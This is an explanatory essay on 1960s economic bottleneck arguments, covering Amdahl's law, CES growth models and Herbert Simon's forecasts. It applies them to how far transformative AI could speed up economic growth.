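# Bottleneck arguments about automation in 1960s economics and what they say about transformative AI

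## What a bottleneck argument claims

In the 1960s, economists in the United States argued over whether computers and automatic machinery would soon transform the economy. Several of them reasoned that the slowest or scarcest part of the economy would limit how fast it changed, however good the machines became. Growth economists now make much the same argument about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

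A bottleneck is a task, input or sector that is essential to production and improves more slowly than the rest. In a bottleneck argument, rapid progress in some parts of the economy raises total output only as far as the slowest essential part allows. Few economists of the 1960s used the word, and none wrote about transformative AI, so the application to AI is a later interpretation of their work.

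Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy depend heavily on whether this reasoning is right. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to bottlenecks, because economists treat them as serious constraints on growth, while AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years.

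### Tasks that need each other

Economists who study automation divide production into tasks, the separate pieces of work that together produce a good or service. A machine shop that makes pump housings has to cut and drill the metal, then fit and inspect the result. Cutting and inspecting are complements, because more of one raises the value of the other, whereas a lathe operator and an automatic lathe are substitutes, because one can replace the other.

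The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose cutting becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to inspection. With an elasticity of two, producers raise the ratio of cutting to inspection by about 2 per cent. With an elasticity of zero, they do not change it at all, since every housing needs a fixed amount of both. When the elasticity is above one, producers spend a growing share of their money on the input that has become cheaper, but when it is below one, a growing share goes to the other input, which is scarcer and limits output. The growth economists Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity below one for this reason in their 2026 model of automation and AI, a leading statement of the economists' side. This makes every task essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

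*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adopts a more formal definition from the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the quantity of that task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. The second possibility covers an elasticity of exactly one, where output can keep rising while the quantity of the scarce task stays fixed and each extra hour of it becomes ever more valuable. Below one, only the first possibility remains, so the shop has to get more inspection done to keep increasing its output.

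### Amdahl's arithmetic

Suppose the shop spends ten hours on each housing, nine on cutting and drilling and one on fitting and inspection. If a new machine does the cutting and drilling instantly, each housing still takes an hour to fit and inspect. Output per hour rises tenfold, but further improvements to the machine can't raise it again.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, applied this reasoning to computers in 1967. Many engineers then thought the way forward was to have large numbers of connected processors share a job. Amdahl (1967) replied that part of the job cannot be shared, because its steps have to happen one after another. About 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary computing were for "data management housekeeping", and that share had barely changed in ten years. Amdahl thought engineers might halve it but could hardly cut it to a third of its size, which limited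 the whole system to five to seven times the speed of a single processor. Effort spent on the shareable part was therefore wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

The 1967 paper has no equations. Later writers put its reasoning into a formula, which programmers call Amdahl's law:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. As *s* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*), a ceiling given in course notes such as UMSL's *Moore's Law*. For the shop, *p* is 0.9. A machine that cuts ten times faster multiplies output per hour by 5.3, and one that cuts a hundred times faster multiplies it by 9.2. Any further increase in cutting speed, however large, adds less than one housing per ten hours.

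The formula's weakness as a guide to an economy is that it assumes a fixed mix of tasks. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the law assumes a problem of fixed size. When users give a large machine a larger problem, the sequential share of the work can shrink to almost nothing. Producers can do something similar by moving towards goods that need less of the slow task.

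Nobody knows *p* very well either. An August 2026 essay, *AI's most important number has never been measured*, applies Amdahl's law to office and professional work and finds that the published estimates of the human share all come from studies of how people spend their time now, not of the minimum the work requires. Inspection in the shop may take an hour only because nobody had a reason to shorten it when cutting took nine. Current time use can also understate the human share, because machines create work of their own. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance.

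### A cap on the level and a cap on growth

A tenfold ceiling is a high limit on the level of output. Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to an essay by Charles Jones summarized in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about 116 years. A tenfold rise in ten years would require growth of 26 per cent a year. Economists usually call growth explosive when it is about ten times the normal rate in rich countries today, or roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year, so this would qualify. If AI could quickly do nine-tenths of all work, it would therefore transform the economy even with a bottleneck.

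When *p* is small, the same formula gives only a small gain. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with *p* at 0.02, infinitely fast, free software would raise output only once, by about 2 per cent.

Growth is a separate question because the slow task usually improves a little too. Suppose that every year cutting time in the shop halves while fitting and inspection get 1 per cent faster.

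| Year | Output per hour (start = 1) | Growth over the next year | Share of hours spent on fitting and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 82% | 10% |
| 5 | 8.1 | 14% | 77% |
| 10 | 10.9 | 1.5% | 99% |
| 20 | 12.2 | 1.0% | nearly 100% |

The shop grows rapidly for several years, then its growth slows to 1 per cent a year, the rate of its slowest-improving essential task, even though the cutting machine still doubles its speed every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI research. If the share of work that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, that work takes up more and more of the effective cost of research and eventually determines the rate of progress.

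This ceiling assumes that people still do the last hour of work. If a machine takes over 99 per cent of the original hours, the ceiling rises from ten to a hundred, and at 99.9 per cent it is a thousand. At 100 per cent the formula gives no ceiling. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links (the growth economists' name for bottleneck tasks), and that the large gains will come late. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) starts from the same fact but argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer need human labour. It therefore focuses on how fast tasks pass to machines, and above all on when general-purpose robots arrive. The two disagree about timing, which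 the arithmetic cannot settle. Even full automation would not remove every limit, since AI does not create more land or natural resources.

### Where the slow part can sit

The shop gets its tenfold gain only if many other things also go right, and writers in the 1960s disagreed about what would go wrong.

The machinists must spend the nine hours the machine saves them on fitting and inspection, and the supply of people is limited. Robert Solow, John Pitchford and Kenneth Arrow worked on the growth theory of that limit, including the formula for an economy with a constant elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (such as machines and buildings). In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist who also did early research on artificial intelligence, asked which particular tasks would stay with people. Someone must also buy ten housings instead of one. The economist Robert Heilbroner and the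 Ad Hoc Committee, in its 1964 open letter to President Johnson, *The Triple Revolution*, both saw demand as the problem. The machine also costs money, and in 1965 Simon made the scarcity of capital central. Other shops may take years to install the machine, a delay that concerned the presidential commission that reported in 1966.

A string quartet takes as long to perform however cheap pumps become, and William Baumol built a model in 1967 around sectors, such as live performance, whose productivity hardly rises. Research can also be the slow part, because somebody has to invent the machine that does the last hour of work. Nathan Rosenberg wrote in 1969 about how bottlenecks direct inventors' attention, and I. J. Good had already imagined machines that design better machines. Present-day theorists also disagree about how much research bottlenecks limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026)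 reviews several models in which the research steps that are hard to improve hold back the rest. It also reviews one, by Davidson and colleagues, in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

These obstacles affect output in different ways, so evidence for one kind of bottleneck is often not evidence for another. Slow adoption delays the tenfold gain but doesn't change the limit on output. A shortage of capital may do the same, if saving can fix it. Weak demand leaves machines idle, which keeps output below a limit it could reach. Only an essential task or sector that stays slow caps output in the way Amdahl described.

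### The American debate around 1960

American unemployment averaged about 3 per cent at the end of the Korean War, then crept up, stalling at a higher level at the peak of each business cycle. It rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961, the year *Time* ran an article called "The Automation Jobless" (Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2014). Productivity was also rising fast. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the presidential National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, put the growth of output per hour in the private economy at 3.2 per cent a year between 1947 and 1965, against 2 per cent over the previous 35 years. Much of the difference came from farming, without which the postwar figure was 2.5 per cent, and the earlier period included the Depression. But to many Americans, machines seemed to be causing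 both the rise in output per worker and the rise in unemployment.

Computers and automated machines were still few in the 1960s. ENIAC, the pioneering electronic computer of 1946, weighed 30 tons and could store twenty ten-digit numbers, and by the mid-1960s the whole country had only about 16,000 computers, according to The American Interest. In factories, the Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool that took its instructions from punched paper tape, became a symbol of automation. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst 2013) describes a 1963 photograph in *Life* of one among the 18 workers it could replace. Taken at face value, that figure means the 180 machines in operation could replace some 3,200 workers, in a country where *Time* had counted 5.4 million unemployed two years before. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, began lifting red-hot door handles at a General Motors plant in 1961, but few manufacturers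 followed. Office work had been growing, and Zócalo Public Square's *How ‘Automation’ Made America Work Harder* reports that clerical employment doubled from 4.5 to 9 million between 1947 and 1956. In January 1965 the journalist Charles Silberman wrote in *Fortune* that no major American industry had a single fully automated process, a finding that a contributor to The New York Review of Books used to argue against the alarmists.

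The alarm had begun with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 that automatic machines would bring unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. John Diebold, the consultant who gave "automation" its modern meaning, thought computers would spread through the economy much more slowly than Wiener expected. According to The American Interest, two camps had formed by the early 1960s. Expansionists blamed unemployment on weak demand, while structuralists blamed it on automation. Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, started between the two camps and moved towards the structuralists as factory jobs disappeared.

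A U.S. Senate committee had heard about 26 witnesses by the time it considered a bill for a national commission in 1964. The historian McGee writes in *Confronting Automation* that policymakers enlisted economists to answer an "automation panic". Solow served on the resulting commission with Reuther, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Thomas Watson of IBM. Unemployment had fallen to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965, before the commission reported, and the public soon lost interest.

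Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, published by the American Enterprise Institute in November, compares today's mix of low unemployment and rising fear of automation with the 1960s and suggests that history may hold a lesson for the worriers. The comparison is loose, because unemployment was near 7 per cent when *Time* wrote about the automation jobless. Even a closer match would prove nothing by itself. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, complains that people who are unsure about the present look for a precedent and settle on a story that implies a reassuring ending. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, attribute the dispute over whether AI will transform society more to rival views of technological history than to disagreement about the technology.

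There are at least two possible explanations for why automation did not transform the economy in the 1960s. Perhaps the economy was full of essential tasks that would have stayed slow however good the machines became. Or perhaps the computers and tape-fed tools of the time could take over only a small share of the work. Either would make *p* small in Amdahl's formula, but only the first would give much reason to expect the same result from machines that can do far more.

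## Solow, Pitchford and Arrow: can machines alone keep an economy growing?

If a machine shop keeps buying lathes without hiring anyone, each new lathe adds less output than the last, because the same machinists have to load them all and inspect what they cut. Whether a whole economy has the same problem depends on how well capital can substitute for labour. Between 1956 and 1961, growth theorists reduced that question to one number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ, or sigma), and began to measure it. They were studying whether an economy could grow steadily at all, not automation, but their equations also show when labour is a bottleneck.

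### Why saving runs out of force

An older theory, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed fixed proportions, so that every unit of output took set amounts of capital and labour. In such an economy, Solow wrote in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), "the first bottleneck to be reached limits the rate of output". Machines end up idle if people save enough to build them faster than the workforce grows, and workers end up idle if people save too little. Solow attributed this instability to the assumption of fixed proportions, which he dropped.

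In Solow's model a country makes a single good, which people either consume or save as capital. They save a constant fraction *s* of output, the workforce grows at a constant rate *n*, and doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Capital per worker, *r*, then changes at the rate

$$\dot r = s\,F(r,1) - n\,r$$

where *F*(*r*,1) is the output of one worker using *r* units of capital. The first term is the new capital that comes from each worker's output, and the second is the capital it takes to equip newcomers to the workforce. As *r* rises, the second term grows in proportion. The first grows more slowly, because of diminishing returns, and in the standard case the two eventually meet. Capital per worker then stays constant, and output grows at *n*, no faster than the workforce.

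Suppose output equals the square root of the product of capital and labour, a version of the Cobb-Douglas function that economists commonly use. One worker with one unit of capital makes one unit of output. If people save 20 per cent of output and the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year, output per worker rises until it levels off at 20 units. If they save 30 per cent, it levels off at 30, but total output still ends up growing at 1 per cent a year. Only better technology can keep output per worker rising, and the model takes technology as given.

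Diminishing returns do not always have this effect. In one of Solow's examples the contribution of an extra machine keeps falling too, but towards a positive floor instead of zero. The function is

$$Y=\left(a\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{L}\right)^2$$

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Capital can produce something here without any labour, and the floor is *a*². If *sa*² is greater than *n*, capital per worker and output per worker both rise for ever, with no new technology. *Economic Growth* (2016) notes that economists have known of this possibility since the beginning of this kind of growth theory. It requires diminishing returns to be very weak.

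### The same workforce with a hundred times the machines

The elasticity in that example is two. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Solow popularized a formula that allows any value. Their paper, "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency", had an immediate and substantial effect on economic research, according to Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution:

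$$Y=\left(aK^{\rho}+(1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here *a* is the weight of capital in production. The parameter ρ (rho) expresses the elasticity σ in another form, and is negative when σ is below one and positive when σ is above one. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches one and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.

Set *a* at 0.5, keep labour fixed at one unit, and add capital:

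| Capital | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never pass 2. The first nine extra units of capital add 0.82 to output, and the next ninety add only 0.16. With an elasticity of one, output has no ceiling, but the hundredth unit adds just 0.05, and later units add less and less. With an elasticity of two, the hundredth unit still adds about 0.28, and every later unit adds at least 0.25.

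The elasticity also determines how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, workers start with half of the income in all three economies. When capital reaches 100, their share is 99 per cent if σ is 0.5, still 50 per cent if σ is one, and 9 per cent if σ is two. A falling labour share during a boom in machinery is therefore one sign that machines are replacing labour instead of being held back by a shortage of it.

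### How much saving it takes

John Pitchford, an Australian economist, worked out the consequences for growth in a 1960 article, which Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky (2004) reprinted in *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics*. Pitchford started from a growth model that Trevor Swan had published in the same year as Solow's, and replaced its Cobb-Douglas function with one that allows any elasticity. (Solow had used this function in a talk at Yale, before the 1961 paper made it famous.)

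Capital grows at the rate *sY/K*, the saving rate times output per unit of capital. As machines accumulate, output per unit of capital falls. When σ is one or less, it can fall all the way to zero, so the growth of capital slows until it matches the growth of the workforce. When σ is above one, output per unit of capital cannot fall below *a*^(1/ρ), and capital can never grow more slowly than *s* times that floor. Saving alone can therefore sustain growth in output per worker if

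$$s\,a^{1/\rho}>n$$

In the economy with σ at two, the floor is 0.25. If people save 20 per cent, capital and output eventually grow at 5 per cent a year, well above workforce growth of 1 per cent. If they save 30 per cent, capital and output eventually grow at 7.5 per cent. In this economy, saving a larger share raises growth permanently, which Swan had thought impossible.

An elasticity above one is not enough by itself to keep output per worker growing. At 1.25, with the same weight on capital, the floor on output per unit of capital is about 0.03. Saving 20 per cent of output then guarantees capital growth of 0.6 per cent a year, which is less than the growth of the workforce, and output per worker eventually stops rising. Pitchford also described the reverse case, in which σ is below one and people save so little that the workforce outgrows the capital stock. Capital is then the bottleneck,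 a possibility Herbert Simon took up in another form in 1965.

Pitchford pointed out that economies can take a very long time to reach these long-run rates, and early growth is a poor guide to them. With one unit of capital, one of labour and a saving rate of 20 per cent, output initially grows by 10.5 per cent a year in all three economies in the table. Growth then slows towards 1 per cent in two of them and 5 per cent in the third. Pitchford proved that growth in an economy that meets the condition never falls below its long-run rate, so the third economy always grows by at least 5 per cent a year. But nobody in 1960 knew which case applied to the real economy. Pitchford had no values for σ or for capital's weight, only a hint that σ might be near one because Cobb-Douglas functions fitted the data.

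### Measuring the elasticity

In 1961, Arrow and three co-authors tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Their data, described in Nerlove's *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions* (1967), came from censuses of manufacturing in nineteen countries between 1950 and 1955. They compared the same industry in rich and poor countries and plotted the logarithm of value added per worker (the value of output minus bought-in materials) against the logarithm of the wage. If firms hire until the last worker adds just enough to cover the wage, the slope of the line equals σ, so they could make their main estimates without measuring capital. In an industry where σ is one, a country with double the wage has double the value added per worker. In dairying, where they estimated σ at 0.72, it has only about 65 per cent more.

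They estimated σ for 24 industries, from 0.72 in dairy products to 1.01 in non-ferrous metals. All but one were below 1, though often only slightly. Victor Fuchs repeated the calculation in 1963, allowing for differences between richer and poorer countries, and most of the estimates rose.

| Industry | Arrow and co-authors, 1961 | Fuchs, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy products | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Tobacco | 0.75 | 1.22 |
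| Knitting mills | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Iron and steel | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Basic chemicals | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| Furniture | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Glass | 1.00 | 1.27 |

Nerlove could clearly distinguish Fuchs's figure from one only in the glass industry and the iron and steel industry. So a single adjustment removed most of the evidence that labour limited output in the industries studied.

Other corrections pointed the opposite way. Using capital data for four industries in five countries, Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow found in 1961 that high-wage countries also used their inputs more efficiently, which pulls the estimates towards one. Correcting for this lowers an estimate of 0.9 to about 0.86 and one of 0.72 to 0.6. Wassily Leontief, reviewing Minhas's work in 1964, doubted that a year of labour was equivalent across countries. If it was not, the slope might mainly measure how firms substitute between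 better and worse workers, rather than between workers and machines.

Comparisons within the United States did not settle the matter. For electrical machinery, one economist found an elasticity of 1.26 using figures for 1957, while Solow found 0.37 using figures for 1956 that grouped the states into regions. Nerlove concluded that even slight changes in the period or the definitions tended to produce drastically different estimates.

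A calculation by Richard Nelson in 1965 suggests why σ was so hard to estimate. Between 1947 and 1960 the American capital stock grew about 3 per cent a year faster than the labour force. With labour earning two-thirds of income, cutting σ from one to one-half would have lowered annual growth by only 0.01 of a percentage point. Nelson took this as a reason not to use the new formula for short periods. But in his approximation the effect depends on the square of the gap between the two growth rates. If capital grew 30 per cent a year faster than labour, the same change in σ would lower growth by about a full percentage point in the first year alone. The elasticity could therefore have a large effect on growth in an economy that builds machines very quickly, even though its effect was almost undetectable in the data of the 1950s.

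Most later estimates are lower than those of 1961. Studies of American firms and time series published between 2004 and 2014 mostly put σ at about 0.6 or 0.7. But Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman argued in 2014 that capital and labour already substitute for each other easily, with an elasticity above one. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek take σ to be no higher than one, relying on a broad 2022 survey of the estimates by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues.

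In the CES formula, figures of this size imply a low limit on how much machines alone can raise output. If capital earns a third of income at the start and σ is 0.6, giving the same workforce unlimited machines would raise output to about 1.8 times its present level. With σ at 0.7, the limit is about 2.6 times. Adding more of the machines that firms already use would therefore not transform a rich economy.

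### If AI raises the elasticity

AI might change the elasticity itself. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative when it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own, and their condition for faster growth is Pitchford's with technology added. They write production as

$$Y=\left((AK)^{\rho}+(BL)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *A* measures the productivity of capital and *B* that of labour. With σ above one and capital abundant, output approaches *AK*, so *A* plays the part of Pitchford's floor, *a*^(1/ρ). The workforce is constant, but better technology makes each worker more productive at a rate *g_B*, which has been about 2 per cent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. When σ is below one, long-run growth is the smaller of *sA* and *g_B*. When σ rises above one, it becomes the larger of the two. AI that pushes σ across that line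 therefore speeds up growth if

$$sA>g_B$$

With a saving rate of 20 per cent and *A* at 0.25, growth would rise from 2 to 5 per cent a year. Few rich countries have sustained 5 per cent for long, but it is far below explosive growth. To reach 25 per cent a year from saving alone, *A* would have to be 1.25, meaning that a machine produces more than its own cost every year. If a tenth of all machines wore out each year, *A* would have to be 1.75. So for AI to cause explosive growth, machines would have to be very productive as well as able to replace people.

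Trammell and Korinek expect *A* to rise once labour is no longer the bottleneck. Until then, inventors profit most from making workers more productive. Afterwards they have more reason to improve machines, which raises *A* and therefore the growth rate *sA*. Land and other natural resources would slow this down, but perhaps not by much. They now earn less than 5 per cent of income, and if their share stayed at 5 per cent, full automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold in their model. But if resources became a strict bottleneck, their share would grow and output would eventually stall.

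### Machines that nobody has measured

Every estimate of σ comes from data on machines that needed people. The 1961 data covered a very wide range of wages, with the highest in an industry often ten or twenty times the lowest, so they are a fair test of how producers respond when labour gets expensive. But those producers were all choosing among the machines of the early 1950s, so the elasticity for looms and lathes is weak evidence about a robot that can do a weaver's or a machinist's whole job.

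Such a robot could even be technically possible without affecting the estimates. Trammell and Korinek point out in the 2023 version of their review that firms buy both of two perfect substitutes only when they cost the same. If a robot that can replace a worker costs more than the worker, nobody builds it, so it doesn't appear in the data. A fall in its price could then lead firms to replace workers without any change in the elasticity.

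The 2025 revision includes a model of this, based on work by Robin Hanson and others. Capital can serve either as ordinary equipment, which workers use, or as robots, which replace workers. At first robots are too expensive and all capital is equipment. An economist with perfect data would measure an elasticity of exactly one and find nothing unusual. Firms start to build robots when capital per worker passes a threshold:

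$$\frac{K}{L}>\frac{1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Here 1/θ is the price of a robot that does one worker's job, and α is equipment's share of income. If α is one-third, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. Suppose capital per worker is $250,000 and a robot costs $2 million. If capital per worker grows by 2 per cent a year and the price of robots stays the same, firms will build the first robots in about 70 years. If the price instead halves every two years, they will build them in about four years. Beyond the threshold, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin, however substitutable economists measured them to be before it.

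Hanson estimated in 2001 that growth could jump from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent once robots become worth using, in a model where the cost of effective capital halves every two years. The 45 per cent figure depends heavily on that halving, which is roughly how fast computer chips have become cheaper. Factories, vehicles and robot arms have not become cheaper nearly that fast.

One reply to the objection is that the economy still shows no sign that machines are becoming good substitutes for labour in general. In 2021, William Nordhaus proposed testing for this by checking whether growth and capital's share of income are rising, and whether computers and software make up a rapidly growing part of the capital stock. He found little evidence of these trends, and Trammell and Korinek report that updating the tests to 2025 does not change the conclusion. They also found no sign of such a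 shift in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

This is good evidence that labour is still a bottleneck, but weaker evidence that it will remain one, because in the robot model the same tests would show nothing until the threshold was close. A more useful warning sign would be how the price of a machine that can do a whole job compares with the wage of the person who does it now.

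Another reply is that people will move to new kinds of work, as they have before. Trammell and Korinek accept that this has happened and that counting today's automated tasks may make full automation look closer than it is. But they argue that people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, so machines with all of them could also do any new work people might invent for themselves. Capital could then replace labour completely even if tasks remained complements, because the elasticity among tasks, which Charles Jones and others use in their models of AI, is different from σ.

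The harder requirement is that "all human work" has to include building the machines. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray studied an economy in which robots can fully replace people in making ordinary goods, while making robots takes both capital and labour. If only people can supply that labour, output still stops growing, though at a higher level than it would without robots. Output keeps growing only if robots can also help make robots and if, with plenty of capital available, each robot used for this adds more than one robot to production.

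The bottleneck can also be in making consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can reproduce themselves without human help, but consumer goods still need people and capital is a poor substitute for them. The stock of machines would then grow very quickly, while consumption would grow only as fast as the productivity of the workers who make those goods.

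## Herbert Simon in 1960: which work would stay with people

Growth theorists of the time treated labour as a single input. Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, asked what work people would do once computers had spread. His essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" appeared in 1960 in a volume marking ten years of Carnegie's business school. The editors had set the question, and Simon answered by describing the company of 1985.

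In 1956, Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had introduced a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's work of logic. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported that at least one of the proofs was shorter than the original. Simon therefore expected computers to take over a good deal of thinking as well as bookkeeping, but he did not expect mass unemployment.

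### Better at everything, but not equally

Simon's reason was comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo. Under this principle, work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. Simon wrote that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, companies will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Likewise, if computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at settling employees' grievances, companies will use computers for the investment decisions and executives for the grievances.

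The machine shop shows why, with simpler figures than before. Suppose the shop has a robot that can cut 100 pump housings or inspect 10 in an hour, while a worker can cut one or inspect one. The robot is better at both jobs, and working alone it finishes 9.1 housings an hour. If ten workers join it and cut while the robot inspects, the shop finishes 10 an hour. If they inspect instead, and the robot cuts and spends its remaining time inspecting, the shop finishes 18.2. The second arrangement is better because in the time it takes to inspect one housing, the robot could cut ten, but a worker could cut only one.

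Economists now use the same principle to model automation. The Economist's *Robocolleague* (2013) describes work by David Autor of MIT in which firms divide tasks between capital and workers according to comparative advantage.

### Brains, hands and legs

To get from the principle to a forecast, Simon had to guess where machines would be relatively weakest. People had already lost their place as a source of power, and machines were taking over simple, repetitive sequences of looking, deciding and handling. Simon thought people kept their greatest advantage in three things:

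- using the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver
- using the senses and hands flexibly
- using the legs, on rough ground as well as smooth, to take the brain, senses and hands wherever someone needs them

Simon thought some of these were safer from automation than others. He wrote that it would be surprising if computers did not match the brain's problem solving within ten years, but that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs."

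All three advantages are forms of flexibility, and a company can often avoid needing flexibility. Simon pointed out that one can either design a machine to cope with a changing environment or simplify the environment until an inflexible machine can cope. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, the most favourable modern reading of the essay, illustrates this with travel across the American continent. Early explorers walked and climbed. Railway companies laid track, which let a locomotive carry far more than any walker as long as nothing unexpected lay on the line. An assembly line also simplifies the environment for its machines, and the people around it deal with the variation that the engineers could not remove.

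The occupations Simon expected to remain follow from this. In Langlois's summary, they included small-scale jobs that need hand and eye, some of them routine but not worth the cost of automating. Maintenance workers would remain, as would managers to deal with whatever is out of the ordinary, though fewer managers would spend their time supervising. Designers would work on products, production processes and organizations. People would also still provide personal services, where the unpredictable part of the environment is other people. Langlois reads Simon as expecting people to move over time from the leftover manual jobs and routine maintenance into design, management and service. Simon himself wrote that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen."

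That drift is hard to reconcile with Simon's own view of the technology. He expected computers to match the brain well before robots matched the hand, so comparative advantage should have pushed people towards manual work and away from design. He did not claim much precision for any of this, and elsewhere called it "armchair analysis".

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast, that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do", seems to contradict the essay. It comes from another work of the same year, *The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon 1960). The essay makes a similar forecast, that in "much less than twenty-five years" it will be technically possible for machines to take over "any and all human functions in organizations".

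Some writers misdate Simon's twenty-year forecast. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an online list of failed predictions, takes it from Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, and so makes it fall due in 1985. The 1965 book seems to have reprinted both earlier works. Gray (1970), a library-science student who reviewed it for a student newspaper, found the twenty-five-year forecast in it. The reading guide *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001* lists *The Shape of Automation* and *The New Science of Management Decision* as one book with two titles. Counting from 1960, Simon expected machines to be capable of any human work by 1980, and of any function in an organization well before 1985.

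Simon had already made similar forecasts in a 1957 talk written with Newell, which Conversable Economist quotes at length. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, and that computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would take seriously. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. In 1964, with three years left, he told *Fortune* that the forecasts still stood. A computer beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997.

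Not everyone in the field agreed. Arthur Samuel, a consultant to IBM whose checkers program regularly beat him, held that a machine could do nothing clever until a person had understood the task well enough to show it how. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty. Muehlhauser (2016), whose history of AI forecasts includes the survey, doubts that Simon's twenty-year prediction was about human-level AI. In the passage containing that prediction, Simon says that people will keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face service.

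But keeping a comparative advantage doesn't show that people are better at anything. The workers in the shop have one in inspection, though the robot inspects ten times as fast. In the passage, Simon separated what machines could do from what people would do, starting the sentence about machines with "Technologically" and the next one, about people, with "Economically". RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) had already made this distinction, suggesting that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

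According to Gray, Simon called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative. As an economic conservative, he believed the economy would absorb these machines as it had absorbed earlier ones. In a letter defending the 1965 book against Robert Heilbroner, Simon (1966) wrote that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs.

The radical half matters more for the bottleneck argument. The table shows the shop's hourly output with ten workers inspecting, as the number of robots grows.

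| Robots | Housings per hour if robots can also inspect | Housings per hour if only people can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 27.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |

People do much the same inspection work in the middle and last columns, so a visitor to the shop could not tell from seeing them at work whether they limit output. In the middle column, each new robot adds 9.1 housings an hour by dividing its time between cutting and inspecting. More robots add nothing in the last column, because the people inspecting are a bottleneck. The work that stays with people therefore limits output only if Simon's technical forecast is wrong for at least one essential task.

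### The company of 1985

The technical forecast failed on either date. In a 1983 interview with *Creative Computing*, two years before machines were supposed to be able to do a physician's whole job, Simon cited a medical program called Caduceus as an example of progress. It was good enough at diagnosis that a physician with a difficult case might want to consult it. Simon had also expected clerical work to be easier to automate than factory work. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices* (1985) still counted about 45 million Americans working in offices, and Hunt and Hunt's review of thirty years of clerical employment found that clerical jobs were the largest single occupational group.

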